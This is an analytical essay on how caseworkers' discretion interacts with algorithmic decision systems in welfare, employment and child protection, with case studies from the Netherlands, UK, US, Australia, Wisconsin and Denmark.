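# Caseworkers between citizens and algorithmic decisions in public services: discretion, challenge and responsibility

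## What caseworkers decide and where algorithms enter

Public agencies use software to help decide individual citizens' cases in welfare, employment services, child protection and care. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, classifies, selects or decides such cases, together with the procedures around it. A caseworker is the public employee or contractor who handles the cases and, in many services, meets the citizen. Agencies often present caseworkers as the safeguard who can correct the software's mistakes. How far they can do so depends on what they decide and at what point the software comes in.

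### A claim for a student grant

Before the mid-1960s, a student applying for a state grant in the Netherlands depended heavily on one official's judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how an officer at the State Student Grants Department decided whether the applicant was gifted enough to study and poor enough to need help, and then how much to pay. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the officer estimated their income. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Officers knew most of their students, and sometimes telephoned them or the dean to ask how they were getting on. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A superior signed off the decisions, but the ministry regarded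 a grant as more of a favour than a right, and two students in the same situation could get quite different decisions.

Some of these choices look like good casework and others like plain prejudice. The same latitude allowed both.

### Why rules leave room for judgement

The standard account of that latitude is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). He called public workers street-level bureaucrats if they deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, which is the room to choose between permitted courses of action in an individual case. Examples include police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines add up to the policy that citizens actually receive, regardless of what the legislature wrote.

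Lipsky thought more detailed rules could give caseworkers more discretion. Regulations in most American welfare departments were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could apply only the most basic ones consistently and had to choose among the rest. He also thought some situations were too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and that the public wanted officials to respond to individuals with compassion as well as impartiality. Discretion also persists, he added, because it encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. Clients could easily go on believing this after workers have lost that discretion.

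Caseworkers are also short of time. Their caseloads are large, so workers who are supposed to respond to individuals process them in batches and invent shortcuts. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, describes the resulting dilemma in Rorotoko. When a client opens up about a sensitive personal problem while the waiting room is full, the worker must either listen or cut the story short. Zacka says many workers cope by committing themselves to one part of the role, such as efficiency or responsiveness, at the expense of the others. What a citizen gets therefore depends partly on which caseworker they see.

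Lipsky describes one case in which an official used discretion to soften a severe law and another in which staff used it to get around a racial integration rule. Under New York State's mandatory sentences for drug dealers, addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began to charge them with lesser offences whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white tenants of the better projects. They read the exceptions generously for these applicants and told them how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, so a worker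 could help an applicant just by finding the right folder. Some project managers did not report vacancies to the central office.

Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky traced discretion to how officials cope with administrative dilemmas, not to their own values and preferences. The Boston case does not quite fit this account, because overwork gave staff the opportunity to use discretion, but who benefited depended on their preferences. The cases come from American agencies of the 1960s and 1970s. They show how discretion survives attempts to remove it, but not how often it helps or harms people.

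### From the street to the screen to the system

Computers, meanwhile, greatly reduced the discretion of officers at the Dutch grants office. The first ones, installed in the mid-1960s, stored students' details and printed the officers' decisions. Bovens and Zouridis explain that even this modest use changed the earlier steps in the process. Printing decisions from a template required a fixed set of outcomes, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required the same information from everybody. By the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still handle the case, but only through a screen, and the design of the software has already settled many of the choices.

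A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. Form processors replaced the officers and typed in the students' answers, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From about 1996 the form processors also began to disappear, because applicants entered their own data and the agency linked its computers to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases, and staff instead design and maintain the system, manage production, or deal with enquiries and objections.

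This has considerable advantages. No official checks whether the student came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement might rank last of the three, which is uncomfortable because caseworkers in that arrangement are supposed to catch the computer's mistakes.

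Discretion had also moved to the designers of the computer systems. They have to define the vague terms in a statute before a computer can apply them, and their choice applies to every applicant. The designers of the student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. Automation also made decisions more rigid. Under the old Dutch traffic law, the public prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated scheme that followed.

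Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Child protection seems not to have done so, at least in Norway. For *Caseworkers on the digital streets*, Kvakic and Larsson (2024) held four focus groups with 26 child welfare caseworkers and found several points at which digital tools had increased the need for discretion. Caseworkers had to judge how available to be to families and whether private material they found online belonged in a case. The study is small, and the tools were mostly phones, search engines and social media, so it hardly refutes an argument about automated grants. It is more useful for showing that a decision has several steps, and that technology can narrow the caseworker's choices at one step while widening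 them at another.

### Fixed rules, trained models and the unfamiliar case

The Dutch grant system ran on fixed rules, which people wrote and programmers put into code. With a trained model, a computer instead derives patterns from data about past cases and applies them to new ones. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes how some public employment services train models on large administrative datasets to estimate a jobseeker's probability of long-term unemployment.

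The difference between fixed rules and trained models matters when a caseworker has to explain a result. With a fixed rule, the caseworker can in principle point to a line of text, whereas many trained models provide only a score and perhaps an approximate account of what produced it. Fixed rules can still be complex or unfair. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that thousands of intersecting rules can be too much for anyone to grasp. It also gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could discriminate against women on maternity leave even though every word of it is legible. The paper divides trained systems into models whose workings people can inspect, models whose workings they cannot, general-purpose models, and agentic systems. Researchers often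 fail to keep these types of system separate. In a sample of recent, highly cited papers, Rystrøm and colleagues judged that 41 per cent drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that people and algorithms differ in when they can adapt to a case nobody foresaw. A caseworker can notice that the case is odd, ask what the rule is for, and redraw its boundary before deciding. A trained classifier classifies the case using a boundary that its training has already fixed. The boundary changes only afterwards, if someone reports the mistake and the developers retrain the model, and by then it may have settled many other cases.

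Their example comes from Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested when the company removed photographs of them breastfeeding, and it changed its ban on nudity to allow such pictures. Its moderators then came across cases that the new rule did not cover, such as pictures in which the baby was not actually feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about the reasons for the rule and worked out an answer. The software that later detected nudity removed several of these kinds of picture, following its training.

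A classifier can be highly confident about a case unlike any in its training data. Such a case would not reach a human even if the agency passed on doubtful cases, as Alkhatib and Bernstein favour. Collecting more data may not help much either, because a claimant with a rare combination of circumstances would still be rare in a dataset ten times the size.

This is a theoretical argument illustrated with cases, mostly from online platforms. Alkhatib and Bernstein assume that a system needs feedback or retraining before its rule can change, though they allow that newer methods might alter this. The assumption suits a risk score or a fixed benefit rule well, but it suits a general-purpose language model less well, because a user can describe an unusual case to the model in words and it can work through the considerations before answering. They also concede that human officials have a long record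 of discrimination, so an official who can rethink a rule on the spot may still rethink it unfairly.

### Four uses of an algorithm

How much room the caseworker keeps depends less on the technology than on the job the agency gives it. There are four main possibilities.

1. The algorithm selects cases for attention. Software searches records for signs of possible fraud, say, and an officer investigates the cases it flags. The officer decides those cases and never sees the rest.
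2. The algorithm recommends. In Flanders and Portugal, Considine and colleagues report, the employment services use profiling to suggest whether a jobseeker needs job-matching or new skills, and the adviser accepts or overrides the suggestion.
3. The algorithm decides subject to an override. Its result takes effect unless a caseworker replaces it with a different one.
4. The algorithm decides finally. No caseworker can change the result before it takes effect, although the citizen may still be able to object or appeal. In the Dutch child benefit scheme, software prepares an application from data that the state already holds, the parents verify it, and software determines whether they qualify.

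The way staff use a system can change its role without any change in the code. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s formally assessed every application, with the computer only recommending an outcome. Once they were just pressing a button to accept the recommendation, it was closer to a decision that officers could override but hardly ever did. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a starker case. The government matched benefit records against tax returns, calculated overpayments by averaging people's annual earnings, and sent out debt notices with no human oversight. If an officer had checked each match first, the system would only have selected cases for review. Without that check, its output became the final decision, even though it used simple arithmetic and no trained model.

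These four uses describe the algorithm's role but not its type. Rystrøm and colleagues object to classifying systems by role alone, because a system that makes suggestions might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, and these raise different problems for whoever has to check them.

### The caseworker as arbitrator

An agency that offers the caseworker as the remedy for software errors is in effect promising the citizen an arbitrator. To keep that promise, it has to let the caseworker hear the citizen, see how the system reached its result, change that result, and take responsibility for the change.

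A caseworker who has only some of them can still be useful, but cannot settle the dispute. Help desk staff in a system-level bureaucracy can listen to complaints but cannot change anything. An officer who can replace a score without knowing what went into it cannot tell whether the citizen's objection concerns anything the system took into account. The Boston housing staff did change results, but they answered to nobody for it, because a lost file leaves no reasons for a superior or a court to examine. A caseworker may also have to answer for a result without having had any real chance to change it.

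Not every claimant wants a meeting, although hearing the citizen may sound like the least controversial of the four powers. Considine and colleagues note that people may find online services less stigmatising than appointments at which staff scrutinise their right to a payment. Letting citizens reach a caseworker on request would address that concern better than requiring an interview. Caseworkers also need time to listen, and having too many people to see can prevent that as effectively as any software.

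Unlike a legal arbitrator, who is a third party with no stake in the outcome, a caseworker works for one of the two sides and may have taken part in the decision that the citizen disputes. Contracting out can add a financial interest. Australia contracted out its entire public employment service in 1998, and governments that do this commonly use competition and payments for results to steer providers. Lipsky found that caseworkers quite often resisted their managers, sometimes for their clients' sake and sometimes to get through the day's work, but a citizen who contests a result still has to persuade someone whose pay and workload the other party controls.

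## How software limits a caseworker's discretion

An agency can use software to limit a caseworker's discretion. A manager who wants every caseworker to ask about savings can send an instruction, but a busy caseworker may forget it. If programmers make the question compulsory, the caseworker cannot reach the next screen without entering an answer. The law is the same in both cases, and the caseworker may still make the final decision, but has less choice about how to reach it.

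Software can restrict a caseworker at seven main points.

| Control | What the caseworker can no longer choose | Who chooses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of cases | Which claims to examine and which to leave alone | The people who build the selection model and set how many claims it flags |
| Order of questions | What to ask first, and when to follow up an unexpected answer | The designers of the screens |
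| Required fields | Which facts matter, and when there is enough information to decide | The designers, and the policy staff who approve the form |
| Available options | Any outcome or reason missing from the menu | Whoever writes the menu |
| Defaults | What happens if nobody acts | The policy staff who set the default |
| Permission to override | Whether to depart from the system's result | The managers or policy staff who grant or withhold permission |
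| Record sent to managers | What a supervisor learns about the case | The managers who decide what to count |

Some of these controls help the citizen, such as a compulsory question about illness that a caseworker might otherwise forget to ask. The others do more harm when nobody who knows the case can make the choice that the caseworker can no longer make.

### Which cases reach the desk

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to a spokesperson, a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. The department's permanent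 secretary, Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

The assurance may well be true, but it covers only the decision at the end of a review. Choosing whom to review is also a decision, and most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, says only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors. That figure matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which records 1,149,940 completed reviews between 2022 and March 2025 and 243,600 claims with something incorrect. Those incorrect claims include underpayments, so the department owed some of these people money.

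The proportion of reviews that found something wrong fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 24 and then 20 per cent, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 a year to about 924,000. Perhaps the department started with the claims that looked riskiest and has since had to review less risky ones. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the department aimed to carry out around 8 million reviews if funding continued. At a rate of 21 per cent, more than six million of those would find nothing wrong.

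These figures stop in March 2025, so they do not measure the new model. The 21 per cent figure cannot be judged good or bad without knowing how many errors the department would find by reviewing claims at random. A model that found errors more reliably would spare many people a pointless review, which is an argument for the trial.

Unfair selection is harder for staff to correct. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Because reviewing officers never see the claims the model passed over, they could decide every case fairly while one group still faced far more reviews than another. Claimants cannot easily check for this either, since the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to stop people gaming them.

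In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The department replied in October 2026 that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no breakdown. The word "directly" means the reply does not rule out a model that picks claims for a review, after which an officer might suspect fraud.

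Caseworkers may not know why a claim has been sent to them. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes an earlier system, which the legal campaign group investigated for three years. The algorithm gave each claimant a risk score, and a caseworker reviewed every case without seeing the score. Hiding the score has some merit because caseworkers cannot defer to a number they do not have, but it also means they cannot tell the claimant what prompted the review.

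Human review could still filter out the model's mistakes, but there is little evidence on how often it does. DWP told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests for advance payments over three years after another model flagged them as high-risk. Assessing how much the staff's judgement mattered also requires the number of flagged requests they approved, because 7,000 rejections could be nearly all of the flagged requests or only one in ten.

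The review itself can do harm. Research on this is at an early stage. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) describes its 22 interviews with claimants as the first empirical study of the scheme. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. One review of her claim ran from August 2024 to July 2025, and during it she attempted to take her own life. Her GP warned the department that she was a suicide risk. Within three months the department began another review, then apologised because it should have waited at least six months, and restarted the review in March 2026. It opened a third in November, again too soon, and only afterwards told her that there would be no more.

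A promise that staff would decide the outcome of each review would not have helped this claimant much, because she needed somebody who knew her history to decide whether to open one. Her case does not show software picking out a claimant with a faultless record, since Disability News Service does not connect it with the machine learning model and the first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000.

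### The order of questions and the options on the screen

The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first decide disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains that eCAT takes examiners through a five-step evaluation in a series of screens and required fields. It does not alter the regulation that sets the five steps, but it determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and the format of their explanations. It also generates the Disability Determination Explanation from their answers, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of the record that administrative law judges and federal courts later read.

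If the regulation permits two ways of reasoning about a claim but the software's screens provide for only one, an examiner who would have used the other has nowhere to enter it. The finished explanation gives a complete, orderly argument based on the one the software supports, so a judge reading it has no reason to ask why the alternative is missing. A judge who did think about it would probably assume that the examiner found the alternative unpersuasive. The claimant would also find it hard to challenge the reasons for rejecting an argument that nobody considered.

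Talbert's main example is version 9.0 of eCAT, in which the agency stopped examiners from using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The rule is one of those that relate a claimant's capacity for work to a finding on disability. The agency reconfigured the program without changing the regulation. This is a fairly mild example of hidden policymaking. Talbert says the aim was to prevent examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so the agency may simply have been stopping a common mistake.

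In his other, more drastic example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people, and at one point the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved releases. Some releases evidently continued, but removing the option made them much rarer without any change in the law.

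US agencies must usually give public notice and invite comments before they adopt a binding rule. Talbert argues that some software changes should go through the same procedure. He would require it where an agency makes a system mandatory for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, where the design rules out lawful lines of reasoning across many cases, and where the output becomes part of the record that courts review. Small changes to the interface would not qualify. An agency could object that a tool like eCAT only organises decisions that examiners still make one by one. Talbert answers that examiners cannot adjust the design, even for an unusual case.

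I would put the crux elsewhere, in a practical detail of the screens.

Most of the problem goes away if examiners can type an unlisted line of reasoning into a free-text box and the text appears in the final explanation. His argument is strong if they cannot do this, or if it takes so long that nobody does.

### A discretion missing from the software

In Australia, software continued to cancel payments automatically after Parliament had given officials a choice about whether to cancel them. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, job searches or other tasks required for their benefits. Jobseekers receive demerits for missed tasks, and those with enough demerits enter the "Penalty Zone", where a third failure can end their payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and the agency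 Services Australia decides on cancellations.

Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

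The software had no step for that question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that when officials found no reasonable excuse, they recorded the failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment. An official who thought cancellation too harsh could presumably have prevented it only by accepting an excuse they did not believe or by not recording a real failure. Few seem to have faced that dilemma, since the Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the new question either. Adding a step to the software would not have been enough without also explaining its purpose to officials.

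DEWR said it had changed nothing because it meant the amendment to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Outside lawyers advising on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023, but DEWR took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

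The published counts of people affected differ but can be reconciled. The Ombudsman's first report gives 964 people who lost payments under the amended provision between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 decisions affecting the same 964 people, so some lost a payment more than once. Another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically after the July pause, under a different section of the Act that DEWR did not pause until September. This brings the total to 1,009, the figure in Information Age, and accounts for the "more than 1,000" that Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The Ombudsman's second report also cites a Guardian figure of more than 300,000 when noting concerns about other cancellations, but does not present it as its own finding.

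With each cancellation, the person lost four weeks of income support and had to apply again. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or a recent traumatic separation. Officials with a real choice might well have spared many of them, but nobody can say how many, because officials could still have lawfully decided to cancel.

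In the same framework's Penalty Zone, the system automatically suspends a payment when a jobseeker appears to have missed a requirement, so they have to explain themselves with no money coming in. The Ombudsman found that this undermines jobseekers' ability to challenge penalties. He recommended that they ideally have five days to get in touch or give a valid reason before any suspension. The test of a valid reason could stay the same, but jobseekers who met it would not lose money while waiting to be heard.

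DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted all the first report's recommendations. It also confirmed that the department had paused every payment reduction and cancellation for missed obligations, and would not resume them until it could show that the process was lawful.

### Permission to override and the record sent to managers

An agency may let caseworkers override the software's result whenever they see fit, or it may require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Assessors using Australia's aged care tool cannot override its result at all. Even a modest requirement can limit, in practice, the discretion that caseworkers formally keep. A caseworker with a full waiting room, for example, may accept a doubtful result because justifying a different one would take another twenty minutes.

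Managers can count approvals and refusals in the records they receive, but they may not be able to tell from them whether a caseworker thought hard about a case or clicked through it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite research on Dutch subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that computer monitoring captured social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had exercised.

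The DWP's published figures on its reviews have a similar gap. They give the number of completed reviews, the number of incorrect claims and the money saved, which depends partly on an estimate of how long each overpayment would otherwise have continued. These are reasonable measures for a programme with a target of 5,930 reviewing staff, but an officer who stopped a review because it would endanger somebody like Jane would not add to any of these totals. If managers judge staff by such figures, staff have a reason to finish even a review that they recognise as dangerous.

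Records can also protect citizens from caseworkers. A system that logged every vacancy and offer would have made the Boston housing staff's favouritism much harder to hide.

### Whether discretion moves or disappears

Many researchers think automation moves discretion rather than destroying it. Bovens and Zouridis, for instance, found that it had passed to the designers of the Dutch grant system. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general explanation, taken from the organisational theorist Michel Crozier.

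Crozier studied a state-owned French industrial monopoly that tried to govern its factories by detailed rules. But machines broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair them. As long as they appeared to follow the rules, these workers could largely decide how and when to make repairs, which gave them a great deal of power. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect something similar with algorithms. The system will handle what its designers foresaw, and discretion will be concentrated where uncertainty remains and somebody has to use judgement before the result can take effect.

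This fits the DWP reviews quite well. A model can flag a claim, but an officer still has to decide whether the claimant's documents explain the discrepancy. The people who choose the model's criteria also use judgement, and the claimant will never meet them.

The Australian cancellations fit the theory less well. From April 2022 the law required somebody to judge whether cancellation was appropriate. Officials did not consider the question, and the designers had not decided it either, because the automatic cancellation dated from 2018, when the law allowed no such choice. For more than two years the discretion existed only in the statute. In Crozier's factories a broken machine held up production until a maintenance worker repaired it, but the Australian system kept cancelling payments, and no interruption prompted anyone to investigate. People may gain discretion only over uncertainties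 that hold up the work.

Goldsmith and Yang also argue that AI redistributes discretion, in their case between the levels of an institution. They expect software to take over routine tasks and leave officials more time for complicated decisions. One of their examples is SALER, an early-warning system in the Spanish region of Valencia that looks for financial irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and remain free to interpret or override them. But SALER monitors the government's own purchasing, which is quite different from deciding a family's income. The paper is mainly conceptual and draws on Pääkkönen and colleagues for its theory, so the agreement between the two papers should not count as two independent findings.

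Even when discretion moves elsewhere in the agency, the citizen may be worse off. A manager who sets the threshold for a risk score can have more discretion than any caseworker had, and can use it without hearing from any claimants. The agency as a whole might have as much discretion as before, even though the caseworker who meets the citizen has almost none.

Automation can also bring benefits. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who cannot support themselves. Citizens have been able to apply online since 2015, and in 2017 the town introduced robotic process automation, software that carries out routine administrative steps. The town promotes the scheme partly by promising a decision within a few days. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital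 Discretion*, conclude that digitalisation had a positive effect on how civil servants used their discretion, mainly in terms of ethical, democratic and professional values. For someone with no money for food, a quick decision under consistent rules may matter more than a long conversation with an official.

They also report from their earlier work on automated social services that people looking for help experienced contradictions between the values the service was meant to promote. The Trelleborg study offers little further evidence about this, because the researchers interviewed two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers in the municipality but did not interview or survey any citizens who used the online application.

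Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen's method may also favour automation, because they assessed the scheme against a list of problems that technology might solve, one of which is that discretion is "costly and inefficient". They did look for counterarguments, but they leave the long-term effects and the influence on fair and uniform decisions to future research. Applicants would most want answers on these points, and finding them would mean asking applicants and comparing decisions from before and after the change.

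## How the case file is made and corrected

Software that scores or sorts cases works from the case file. An important detail that a citizen mentions cannot affect the result if nobody enters it or the form has no place for it. So caseworkers who cannot change a result directly may still be able to influence it by changing what they enter. They sometimes do this for good reasons, but the altered entries can mislead anyone who relies on the file later.

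### From a foster parent's account to a payment

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of fieldwork at a private, non-profit child welfare agency in Wisconsin. The state contracts with the agency to support families after investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena and Guha observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. They looked for experienced people because most case managers, the staff who visit families, leave within two years. As a result, only two of the 20 were case managers. The interviews did not include foster parents or children.

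The agency must use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which has 104 items about a child's behaviour, needs and strengths. A caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering the system or moving to a new placement, and then every six months. Caseworkers get the information from the foster parents, generally scoring the items on paper during the conversation and entering the scores into the software at the agency.

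One consultant at the agency described a child who went into "manic depression every year around the holiday season". Each time, one of the foster parents had to give up work to look after the child.

The foster parents could tell a caseworker when the illness comes, what seems to set it off and how it affects them. But CANS covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. A caseworker who completed it accurately in September would record a child who was coping, and the scores would not cover December. The software uses the scores to work out the child's level of need. It then uses that level to recommend mental health services, a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and the amount the state should pay the foster parents. The next routine assessment might be six months away.

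The consultant said that staff edited the scores in anticipation. The foster parents' account loses its context when it is turned into scores, and this step is also the caseworker's last good chance to influence what follows.

The same assessment can also misrepresent a child who is making progress. A clinical therapist at the agency explained that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to deal with what happened to them. Someone comparing two sets of scores would see only that the child had got worse. She did not object to CANS as a structured way to talk about a child, but said that staff often just entered the data, looked for an improvement and made a decision if there was none.

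### One assessment for three decisions

The academics who developed CANS meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The state later reused the answers to set services, placements and payments. Each step is easy to defend. A child with greater needs probably requires a better-trained foster parent, who should probably earn more. Policymakers also expected costs to fall over time because good care would reduce children's needs.

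But linking payments to the assessment gave the people who supplied the information a financial interest in the result. Foster parents lost income when a child improved. One supervisor complained that foster parents who took children to activities and gave them a normal social life were getting half as much as others who made no effort. Another said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next, and that case managers came under pressure to score children higher.

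Caseworkers had their own reasons to go along with this. They considered the basic rate too low, and good foster homes were scarce. If a foster parent gave up, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves make it hard for children to form lasting relationships. New staff learned from experienced colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention.

Staff also changed scores to fit the places available. If the software recommended a residential centre and none had room, they altered the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child's needs. The file would then show a child in a suitable placement, so anyone who used the data to plan services could miss the shortage of residential places.

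Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour of getting a disrupted process to work again. The agency's program director thought CANS was basically policy, and that staff had always interpreted and bent policy to make it work for people. She did not think they were gaming the algorithm.

### What a changed score conceals

The edited scores were arguably more useful than accurate ones for the child who fell ill every winter, because they described the needs of the coming months, which the payment had to cover.

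Most of the harm falls on other people. The agency's data specialists found cases in which payments kept rising when policymakers had expected them to fall. Some children went to therapy they did not need because their scores exaggerated their problems, and an underfunded system paid for it. A caseworker who takes over a file cannot tell from the scores whether a child is ill or a colleague expected the child to become ill. A model trained on the scores would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

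The disagreement also stayed hidden. The scores made CANS look adequate, so the state had less reason to add a question about recurring illness. The fault would have been easier to see if every caseworker had entered accurate scores and complained about the results. But some children would have gone without support in the meantime, so it is hard to blame a caseworker for putting the child first.

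Accurate reporting would not have made the scores objective either. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research that found therapists using CANS were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs. Therapists are trained to recognise these needs, but they also earn money by treating them. For a caseworker, each additional need means more providers to contact and appointments to arrange.

Staff could see every item in CANS, which helped them work out what to change. Hiding the scoring method would make exaggeration harder, but would also prevent corrections like the one for the winter illness. A better remedy would be to let caseworkers enter the current score, the score they expect and the reason for the difference. A supervisor could then check the judgement, and the state could count how often its form failed.

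The agency's own tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"), comes closer to this. Staff meet to discuss a case and score it on seven aspects, including the child's relationships and the triggers that cause serious distress. One trained team member does the scoring so that the others can talk freely, and the agency links the scores to the team's notes. Supervisors then track the scores over time. Staff liked 7ei much better than CANS. Saxena and Guha attribute this to its basis in trauma theory and the agency's heavy investment in training and meetings. Foster parents' pay depended on CANS, so staff also had much less reason to distort the scores in 7ei, which may explain part of their preference.

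Interviews and meetings cannot show how many scores staff changed, or by how much. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier eight-month study of CANS in the same child welfare system. Saxena and Guha worked on both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

### Notes that colleagues rely on

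Caseworkers also depend on what their colleagues have written. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) examines this in Danish job placement, where earlier research had found information spread across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. To prepare for a meeting, a caseworker may have to read previous caseworkers' notes, medical reports and documents from a trade union. The caseworkers in the study also left notes to warn one another, for example that somebody had depression or easily became aggressive.

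The job centres register each decision as the work of one caseworker, but Flügge and colleagues argue that the judgement behind it is largely shared. Caseworkers interpret what doctors and colleagues have recorded, and the next caseworker builds on their interpretation. This can spare people from explaining themselves repeatedly, but it can also mean that a note about aggression affects every later meeting, perhaps long after the single incident that prompted it.

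One of the interviews shows a caseworker using a category for its legal effect. A claimant classed as "job-ready" had used cannabis heavily for several years. Neither her cannabis use nor treatment for it was enough to suspend the requirements she had to meet, which could include submitting two job applications a week. The caseworker registered her as being on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could concentrate on starting treatment, and suggested a joint meeting with the rehabilitation counsellor. The caseworker expected that the woman would otherwise either not get to rehab or miss her appointments at the job centre, and that she would then have to sanction the woman.

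This was probably a sensible decision, and Flügge and colleagues treat it as part of balancing legal requirements against a person's wellbeing. But like the edited foster care scores, it gave a category a meaning that someone reading only the data would not know. An analyst who later counted people on sick leave, or trained a model to predict who would take it, would include some people whose caseworkers had wanted to give them time.

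The researchers had begun with a workshop in October 2019 for about 35 caseworkers from different public services, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented 40-year-old jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no part in four decisions about her.

| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
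|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical documents | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin an internship with a "soft start" | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The decision to request medical documents turned out to be less simple than it had looked when it seemed the easiest to automate. The researchers learned this by interviewing four caseworkers and a manager in job placement, then following up with telephone interviews and nine hours of observation. Some claimants take a request for medical records as a sign of distrust, and others are still waiting for a diagnosis. Asking at the wrong moment could damage a relationship that the caseworker needed later. Flügge and colleagues conclude that the workshop had encouraged caseworkers, too, to oversimplify their work, and they interpret the votes with caution. The participants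 were also judging an imaginary system, so the votes do not show how they would use a real one.

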